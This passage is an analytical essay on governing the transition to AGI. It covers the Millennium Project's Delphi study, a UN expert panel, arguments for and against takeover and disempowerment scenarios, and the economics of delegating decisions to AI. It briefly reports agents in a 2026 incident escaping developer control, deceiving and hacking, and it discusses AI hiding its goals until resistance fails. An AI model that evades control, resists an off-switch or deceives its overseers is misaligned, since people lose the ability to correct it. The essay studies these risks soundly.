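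A Delphi survey collects expert judgement on questions that nobody can yet settle with data. In the traditional version, organisers send out a questionnaire, share the answers and the reasons behind them, and use the results to write the next questionnaire. A Real-Time Delphi stays open online for weeks, and participants can return repeatedly to read other people's comments and change their own answers. A participant who spots an overlooked problem can then persuade the others without the seniority or loud voice that helps in a meeting.

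### The Millennium Project's study

The Millennium Project, a think tank based in Washington, used both methods in a three-phase study of how to govern the transition from today's AI to AGI. For this study, it defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. The researchers assumed that rules must be in place before such a system exists. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Jerome Glenn, who runs the project, explains why by comparing today's AI to a small child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. He argues that anyone who wants a good adult has to act early.

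The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the first phase, gathered the views of 55 AI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia on 22 questions. The leaders disagreed widely about timing. Geoffrey Hinton would not rule out general-purpose AI within five years, and thought it possible that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Stuart Russell expected that finding the missing ideas would take at least a decade, and that making them work at full scale would take perhaps another. Two of the questions addressed the main objection to strong governance by asking whether some measures might be counterproductive and how treaties could avoid centralising power.

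In the second phase, a much larger group rated some 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. The project usually describes this group as 335 people from 65 countries. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives more detail. The Real-Time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and 338 people signed in, of whom 229 answered at least one question. Between 179 and 190 people rated the effectiveness of each model:

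| Model of global governance | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, helped by narrow AI systems that carry out set tasks | 51% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% |
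| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The remaining raters gave each model a 50/50 chance of being effective.

Some of the regulations were much more popular. Three-quarters of raters gave nine or ten out of ten to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch, 74% did so for a rule that it must always identify itself as AI, and 57% did so for requiring developers to prove safety before getting a licence. Support was lower for more intrusive enforcement. Only 40% gave a nine or ten to letting a UN agency inspect an AGI's code at random, 38% to cutting off the chips or electricity of serious repeat offenders, and 29% to continuous auditing through software inside every AGI.

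The third phase produced five scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success. The project had first drafts by July 2024, and The Millennium Project (2026) released all three phases that August in a 169-page report. One of the five scenario authors, the British futurist David Wood, had published a story of failed governance on his blog in June 2024. In *Dateline*, Wood (2024) imagines an isolated AI looking back on the end of humanity from 1 January 2036. In the story, people ignore real warnings, such as the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, and then fictional ones, including a virus that kills nearly a billion people after a terrorist group gets an AI system to design it. A UN assembly spends its time on present-day harms, a distraction that enthusiasts for rapid progress encourage. A coalition for safety wins pledges that many signatories don't mean, and a secretive developer builds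 superintelligence first. Wood calls the scenario "self-unfulfilling" because he hopes it will lead readers to prevent it.

### What the study can establish

The 55 leaders answered only the questions they preferred, and for some leaders the researchers used statements already online. The first phase is therefore more an organised collection of opinions than a survey. Several of the leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were running companies that aimed to build AGI.

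The second phase reached many more countries, but the project recruited participants through its own local groups and contacts. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. People who volunteer to rate plans for a UN agency probably trust such agencies more than most people do. Most participants agreed that governance had to be both global and national, but their agreement is weak evidence for that view.

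The ratings only weakly support the ranking of the models. The top model got a favourable rating from 90 of 179 people, barely half. Only ten points separate first place from last, and even if the raters had been a random sample, which they weren't, each percentage would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. Two nearly opposite ideas also got similar support, with 45% favouring AGI that nobody owns and 42% favouring international supervision of the strongest chips. The chip-supervision model had by far the most opponents, but it would also restrict developers the most, so its poor rating may reflect a dislike of the method as much as a judgement that it would fail.

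Delphi ratings are opinions, and participants may be judging different things. One participant gave a ten to a system for spotting early signs of superintelligence, partly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. The same person gave a seven to another proposal that seemed unrealistic but worth striving for. 60% of raters gave top marks to making AGI respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, although another participant pointed out that Asimov invented the laws for fiction and repeatedly showed them failing.

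Given that objection, the comments are more useful than the scores. Participants noted that attackers could target an off-switch, and that suddenly shutting down an AGI could be deadly if a hospital depended on it. One suggested switching off separate modules instead. A designer could use this advice even if only one participant had thought of it.

The scenarios have a different weakness. Wood's story treats commercial haste, religious extremism, climate chaos, bad philosophy and wishful thinking as failures that better governance could have corrected. If every bad outcome counts as a failure of governance, then governance is decisive by definition. A fairer test would include a scenario in which good institutions fail to prevent a disaster and another in which bad institutions avoid one by luck. Detail can also mislead, because each added step makes a story more vivid but, as with Carlsmith's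 chain of premises, less probable.

Scenarios are a good way to find weak points in a plan. Avin (2024), reviewing methods for exploring futures with AI, considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data. Glenn writes that, without regulation, it is "inevitable" that humanity will lose control of superintelligence. These tools can't support that claim, because presenting several possible futures doesn't show that one of them is certain.

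### From the former presidents' panel to the UN

The study led to a more official project. In 2024, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents, asked for a panel of AGI experts. Glenn chaired it, and its eight other members included Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Lan Xue of China. The panel released its report in May 2025. Long extracts appear in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on Wood's blog.

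The panel listed six outcomes to prevent: irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on vital infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, existential catastrophe, and the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring. The list covers both takeover by AI and rule by a small group, and the passage on concentrated power also mentions "widespread disempowerment". The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and to consider four measures there:

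- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments early.
- An international certification system would check that AGI was secure and trustworthy.
- A framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves details to later protocols, would define levels of risk and "red lines" for development.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN needed an AGI agency, perhaps something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

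The panel itself noted that this plan may be too slow, because AGI might arrive before 2030 and international institutions take years to build. Countries adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005. An observatory could start much sooner, though it could only issue warnings.

The UN was already working on AI in general. In September 2024, an advisory body set up by the Secretary-General recommended an international scientific panel and a new policy dialogue, according to Fudan University. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and the management of AI, according to UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said in a statement on the United Nations website that the risks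 "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high on the present course.

AGI has received much less attention in this work than Glenn's panel wanted. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides prepared for the former presidents that May, Glenn (2026) relays Bengio's complaint that the scientific panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio reported that one group was looking at misalignment, but most members worried more about inequality, human rights and other current harms. He said both academics and people with industry ties were resisting material they found hypothetical. They would accept a mention of AI deception, but not of loss of control as a plausible consequence. In the same slides, Glenn still suggested that member states request a special session and that someone draft a resolution to begin the feasibility study. An open letter issued through the Club of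 Rome had also called for the session, and Fucsko (2026) defended that request in *A Necessary Precaution*.

This looks rather like the distracted UN assembly in Wood's scenario. But concentration of power was one of the dangers that most concerned the members, and Glenn's panel listed it too. A UN body that watched it closely would guard against one of the main routes to disempowerment. The larger gap is loss of control, which became harder to call hypothetical after the Hugging Face attack.

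Negotiators would also have to agree on what they were regulating. Glenn now divides AGI into three stages. Early AGI matches people on varied mental tasks, and some experts say it already exists. Mid AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself, and later AGI turns into superintelligence. A convention that applied from the first stage might cover products already on sale, while one that applied only from the second could come too late.

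Russell and Bengio were among the 55 leaders in the first phase and then sat on Glenn's panel. Another panel member, Mariana Todorova, wrote one of the scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, helped pay for the first phase. José Villalobos, who leads the institute's work on a draft treaty, was also on the panel. Because of this overlap, agreement between the study, the panel and the draft treaty should count as much weaker evidence than three independent findings, although such overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the proposals wrong.

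### Refusing to build AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in the essay *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should build AGI. Licensing, by contrast, assumes that someone will build it and that governments can make it acceptable. Aguirre would ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would enforce this by limiting the computing power used to train and run them. Companies could keep developing narrower tools.

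In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre asks of each danger whether AGI would make the harm possible on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from causing it, and whether institutions exist that would effectively prevent it. Aguirre regards answers of yes, yes and no as the mark of a serious problem. Mass surveillance fits this pattern because AGI could watch every citizen individually, many governments would welcome that, and few countries have courts or laws strong enough to stop it. Ordinary safeguards wouldn't help much here, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb can still replace a workforce or run a surveillance network with its developer's permission.

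Aguirre also sets out four ways a race to AGI could end:

1. The racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to.
2. One of them wins and prevents the others from catching up.
3. They destroy one another's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A country that won the race would have to disable its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, and those rivals would have strong reason to strike first. If nobody won, Aguirre expects the racers to lose control of their machines or to face one another with extremely powerful weapons. Aguirre therefore favours stopping the race and adopting limits that every country can verify.

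The argument shows convincingly that being first does not guarantee safety, but its list of outcomes seems incomplete. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither stopped the Soviet programme by force nor suffered an attack because of its lead. Rivals might also tolerate an AI lead if they thought it was temporary or doubted that it was decisive. Aguirre would presumably reply that self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent, but that depends on how fast the AI improves.

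Limits on computing power are attractive in practice because large data centres are much easier to find than software. But a fixed limit would allow more capable systems every time researchers found a more efficient method. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, and companies would oppose each reduction. A participant in the Millennium Project's Delphi study urged that monitoring begin before better algorithms reduced the need for advanced data centres.

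### Slaughter on human agency

The Australian futurist Richard Slaughter is more interested in why societies so rarely refuse a technology than in which ones to ban. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, published in the journal *Futures*, Slaughter (2024) challenges the belief that each new wave of high technology improves the human condition. He thinks the past twenty years of digital technology suggest a sequence in which a technology first enables people, then makes them dependent, then leaves them vulnerable, and finally threatens them. The internet, for example, began as a source of information and became something that companies and hospitals could not work without, which gave criminals and hostile states a way to attack them.

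This resembles Kaczynski's account of dependence, but Slaughter blames a political choice and reaches a different conclusion. From the late twentieth century, governments in the United States and elsewhere trusted markets, weakened their oversight of companies and lost interest in public bodies that studied the future, such as the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Technology companies learned to act first and deal with objections later. For example, Google's Street View was in wide use before courts could seriously consider whether it should exist. If people made these choices, they can make others, and Slaughter wants to restore their confidence that they can.

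On this account, a new UN agency would achieve little if its officials still assumed that progress meant whatever the industry wanted to sell. This is a useful warning for the Millennium Project, whose researchers pay much more attention to institutions than to the beliefs of the people in them. Slaughter's evidence is one-sided, though. The sequence describes some digital products well, but it isn't a general law, because societies also depend on vaccines and clean water systems, and few people would say that these have reached the stage of threat.

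Slaughter also underestimates the machines. He argues that pattern recognition isn't intelligent and that people needn't feel threatened by computers doing such limited things faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned, cooperated and deceived, whether or not anyone calls that intelligence. But his main argument doesn't need this claim, because a society that hands its decisions to machines loses just as much control however intelligent it considers them.

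### Could governance strong enough to save people enslave them?

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) raises a harder problem for anyone who relies on governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home, for instance, a few murderous people could have ended civilization long ago.

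According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that someone will always want to do terrible things. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general is very unpromising, so the main remedies are much stronger policing and global governance.

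Police might have to stop almost every attempt to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a new technique lets a million people each cause one, and on average one of them tries each year. If police stopped 99% of attempts, there would still be about a 63% chance of at least one success within a century. To bring the chance down to 1%, they would have to stop 99.99%, which would probably mean watching almost everyone almost all the time. Anyone who captured such a surveillance system would have the means to rule permanently, and the totalitarian world government that Caplan fears would be much more likely.

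In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes an approach that needs less surveillance. Researchers would map technologies before anyone develops them, so that governments can see roughly where the catastrophic ones lie and avoid developing them. Ćirković answers the possible objection that this is too complex by comparing it to a car, which looks hopelessly complicated until a mechanic with a good mental map examines it. The comparison is limited because mechanics learn from cars that already exist. A detailed map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies, so someone would have to control access to it.

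Ćirković also proposes that totalitarian oppression can create people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. Her case is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released poison gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, arose in a democracy, though Ćirković might still include it because he counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes. If oppression does create such people, the added attempts could cancel out the benefit of surveillance. A system that stopped 90% of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt them would leave the number of successes unchanged.

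Several participants in the Millennium Project's survey had similar worries. One asked "who regulates the regulators?" and another objected that requiring users to keep logs of what they did with AGI would invite violations of privacy. The riskiest of the rated proposals may be to put UN software inside every AGI and update it continually, like an antivirus program. A third of raters strongly supported this. The software could stop a dangerous system anywhere in the world, but it would also give anyone who controlled or stole the updates access to every AGI.

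Governance could be strong without being so centralised. One participant recommended the model of civil aviation, in which each country licenses and inspects its own aircraft and pilots while the UN coordinates the rules. No single office could then command every system, although a country with lax inspectors would endanger the rest. A treaty could also expire unless its members renewed it, giving them a realistic way to end the arrangement if the agency abused its powers.

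For AI, the best reply to Bostrom's problem is that inspectors can concentrate on a few companies. As long as the most dangerous systems need enormous data centres and scarce chips, governments can check those without reading everyone's messages. Bostrom's problem would return if more efficient methods let people build equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers. One participant in the Delphi thought this had nearly happened already, and that only severe restrictions on owning computers would then work.

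## The case against these scenarios

The best-known case against these scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people stayed in charge of them. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, which they think will not require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

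### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. In chess, a person with a good program can hardly do better than copy its moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. When a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and keep control of the whole system.

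On this view, people lose control only if capable AI systems first acquire a lot of power. Takeover theorists doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they try to make sure powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit how much power the systems get. A trading program that needs a manager's signature for every large transfer can't empty a bank, whatever its goals, unless it can talk the manager into signing. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Some tests suggest that AI is persuasive, but the researchers asked participants to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity.

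Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to take decades. A new method changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Progress is also slower where mistakes do more harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar loop, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

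Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, three to turn into products, five for workers to learn and twenty for organisations to absorb. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only from 30 years to 28.2. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to large advances in the laboratory. They would be wrong if AI sped up the later stages as well.

Even if change is slow, that doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Slow change gives people more time to respond but doesn't ensure that they will. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring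 to AI on most big decisions. If that happened, people would still formally approve the decisions, but the result would be hard to distinguish from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The argument also does little to rule out power concentration. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay with "people and organizations", which could mean very few people. They also name inequality as a likely harm of AI, even if AI is a normal technology.

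### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Ten months later, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents during a test. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public, so the failure occurred during development, whereas the guide had located AI's risks in its use.

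Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI progress is, and therefore how fast it could advance in a single field such as hacking. They now say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved and needs much more investment. They still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment.

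Kapoor and Narayanan believe the incidents support another of their claims, that there will be visible warnings before AI can do great harm. They argue that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

Other predictions have done better. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan pointed out that many software companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. The prediction about forecasting is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits accuracy and good forecasters are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander replied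 that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasters near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people with training, data and software, whose abilities don't depend on biology.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 20 points in spring 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been about as small in spring 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a plateau near human level, but two rounds are too few to show whether AI systems have reached a limit or only paused.

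The most important change is that Narayanan now attaches a condition to the whole theory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a large AI conference in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doubts that even this would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the machines. But he wrote in September that people stay in control only while the overall process leaves them enough opportunities to intervene, and that a fully closed loop could upset this balance. He would regulate that loop before limiting computing power. *AI 2027* describes the same loop as the way a takeover comes about, so part of the dispute is now about whether companies will close it.

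Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that companies who expect their models to work it out are repeating a story from the 1960s. This objection matters a great deal for a scenario like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but much less for gradual disempowerment or a coup, which could happen with machines that are merely cheaper than clerks and more obedient than soldiers. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi address the automated state more directly in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), denying that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

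### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies sliding towards catastrophe almost without opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. Jedlička thinks this repeats the mistake of technological determinism, and describes several social mechanisms that could slow, split or reverse the process.

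People respond to what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, AI companies will still face the anger.

Such beliefs gain political force when people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom to it. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the weavers were.

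Early choices can also fix a technology's course for a long time. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty widths until the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the adoption of one. Decisions about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model may have similarly lasting effects on AI, and countries will make them differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's social protections may soften the loss of jobs, while China's Communist Party can restrict AI by decree. A loss of influence in one place therefore need not become the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

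The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but couldn't speak. People who grow up with AI companions might defend them politically. Others might feel restricted by the machines, and psychologists have found that people who sense a threat to a freedom often become determined to restore it, a response called reactance.

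Jedlička calls the most dramatic result a "social singularity". This is a break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI such as an intelligence explosion. The break may happen before anyone reaches that threshold. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation don't qualify on their own. Predicting a technological singularity might then prevent it.

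Resistance could halt gradual disempowerment if it were strong enough. Suppose that, without resistance, each unit of influence people lose causes a further loss of 1.1 units, so the losses never stop. If strikes and new laws reduce that figure by 0.3, to 0.8, an initial loss of one unit levels off at a total of five. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people's means of resisting shrink with every round, so the reduction shrinks too. In that case, people would have to resist early.

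They can answer the charge that they ignore resistance, since they expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress a revolution, as Jedlička acknowledges. Some of his mechanisms even support their case, because lock-in makes a loss harder to reverse and attachment to AI gives the industry voters. The Luddites show that people fight back, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He presents the mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, without estimating how likely each one is, and says that a gradual loss might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but a turbulent decline could still lead to the same outcome.

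### Protest or effective resistance?

The reaction to AI in 2026 is a first test. Americans were already hostile before the Hugging Face attack became public. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) described polls from that summer in which attitudes ran mostly "from ambivalence to horror". On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people were calling it a "warning shot".

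In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and other employees voiced similar fears in public. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

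Much of this fits Jedlička's account. Predictions of disaster moved people to act, and the nonprofits used the companies' predictions as evidence against them. There was also a push in the other direction. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

But by Jedlička's own standard, this was not yet a social singularity. Anthropic released a new leading model three days before the nonprofits sued, and Google released one six days after. Sinha counts a wave of alarm like this at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause that never came. Kapoor and Narayanan call the public reaction fierce but leave open whether companies will change their behaviour. In *AI is already here*, Pinero De Plaza (2026) suggests that people's limited ability to influence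 AI's course may be a greater problem than its adoption. It is still early, since lawsuits take years and elections are held on a schedule. The evidence so far shows a lot of protest and some costs for the companies, but no change in the direction of development.

Hollywood's screenwriters had a clearer success, on a smaller scale, in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won contract terms that limited how studios could use it. This supports Jedlička, because organised workers changed how an industry adopted the technology. It also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because the writers had leverage only while the studios still needed their scripts.

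Defenders of the scenarios can also point out that the 2026 reaction followed a break-in and warnings of mass death, both of which make headlines. When a ministry lets software draft one more regulation, protesters have no such event to rally around, and Christiano expected that there might never be a moment when everyone could see what they had lost. Takeover theorists argue instead that the public could react to the July attack because investigators found out about it, and that a system with long-range goals would have reason to stay quiet until resistance no longer mattered.

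### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A third group of critics thinks that merely telling these stories does harm. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. On this view, worrying about future machines distracts the public from the companies that already decide how people work, what they read and who watches them.

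After the Hugging Face attack, many security professionals blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. A story about rogue AI can make such negligence sound like an event nobody was responsible for. Klonick (2026) warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the attack was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Sinha adds that words such as "superintelligence" misdirect public concern, whether the speaker is promising paradise or predicting doom.

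Companies may well gain from seeming to have built something immensely powerful, but that doesn't make the warnings false. The motive fits some speakers badly, too. Coxon gave up a job at one of these companies, and Aguirre, who takes the danger just as seriously, wants nobody to build AGI. Talk of rogue machines also didn't protect OpenAI from California, whose complaint is about the company's safeguards.

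In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk draws concern away from present harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were considerably more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

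The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because they didn't measure how legislatures divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited budgets. Attention to present harms can also crowd out attention to loss of control, which was Bengio's complaint about the UN's scientific panel.

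Not all critics of extinction talk accept Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects that label too. The critics' main concern, that a few companies hold too much power, is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Someone who never thought about extinction could still support both the safeguards those three propose and Kapoor and Narayanan's call to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

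## Do competition and convenience force people to hand over decisions?

The resistance Jedlička expects would have to overcome decisions that seemed sensible to the people who made them. A manager who lets software choose suppliers usually has a good reason, and so does a patient who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. People are forced into such decisions to different degrees. A firm that will go bankrupt unless it automates has no real choice, but someone who would lose ten minutes by writing their own email does, even if they always let software write it. A law can relieve the pressure on the firm by binding its rivals too, but it can do little for the email writer, who isn't responding to competition.

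### Rivalry between firms

Managers feel this pressure through customers and investors. Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year and employ people to review every claim. Either could let an AI system decide claims alone, which would save it $3 million. If only one did so, it would also settle claims faster and take business worth $3 million from the other. But the industry learns to recognise organised fraud through its reviewers, who move between the two firms. Each firm that dismisses its reviewers therefore costs both firms $2 million a year in fraud that nobody catches. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

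| | B keeps its reviewers | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviewers | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 14 |
| A delegates to AI | A 14, B 5 | A 9, B 9 |

A and B each earn $4 million more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and earn $9 million, although they would have earned $10 million if both had kept their reviewers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who resists alone gives up $4 million a year and may well lose their job.

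A promise between the firms doesn't change these numbers, but a binding rule does. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a firm that delegates, and they fine it *F*, delegating stops paying once *p* × *F* exceeds $4 million. The fine must exceed $4 million if inspectors catch every offender, or $40 million if they catch one in ten. Under such a rule, both firms keep their reviewers and earn $10 million, so both have a reason to support it.

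Two firms that expect to compete for many years might keep an agreement not to delegate decisions, even without a regulator. Suppose each threatens to delegate for good if the other ever does. A firm that breaks the agreement then earns $4 million more this year but $1 million less in every later year, which isn't worth it if the firm values next year's profit at 80% or more of this year's. The agreement is much more fragile with a dozen firms, or if one firm fears it won't survive the year.

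The example also depends on delegation hurting the insurers themselves. If the lost expertise cost each firm $1 million instead of $2 million, both would earn $11 million by delegating, and neither would want the rule. The claimants and dismissed reviewers would still have less say, but the firms wouldn't bear those losses. Gradual disempowerment looks more like this second case. Outsiders would have to impose the rule on unwilling insurers, and some outsiders would oppose it too, because automation might lower their premiums.

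In late 2026, competitive pressure on most firms to use AI was still fairly weak. About a quarter of US businesses used it, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did (Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. If firms without AI were losing badly to firms with it, these numbers should be higher. The pressure may still grow, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to absorb a new method.

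Surveys of AI use are also weak evidence of delegation, because a firm can use AI to tidy up its emails without handing over any decisions. Google DeepMind has published a more direct figure. AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That is a lot of human involvement at a company with the motive and technical skill to remove it. But the figure doesn't measure how much judgement those people exercised, and a quick correction may count the same as a day of careful thought.

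### Rivalry between states

Governments risk losing wars and influence, as Dafoe's account of competition would predict. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a trade-off that the United States and China both see. AI could improve their intelligence, targeting and command, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But both governments worry about how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons.

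Refusing to hand over decisions can lead to heavy losses when speed matters. A navy that requires an officer to approve every interception may lose a ship to a missile that arrives before the officer has read the screen. Governments have no equivalent of the insurers' regulator, because no court can enforce fines against both the United States and China.

But delegation doesn't always give a country an advantage. If a government let software decide when to launch nuclear weapons, a false alarm could start a war that would destroy the country. Each side would rather keep people in charge of that decision as long as it believes the other side is doing the same, so reassurance may be enough to stop both from delegating it. Agreements to limit delegation should therefore be fairly easy to reach where it endangers the country that delegates, and much harder where it helps win battles.

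### Convenience, and what people ask Claude to decide

Most people who ask a chatbot what to do want to avoid the effort and worry of deciding. They aren't competing with anyone, and deciding for themselves may mean only half an hour of discomfort.

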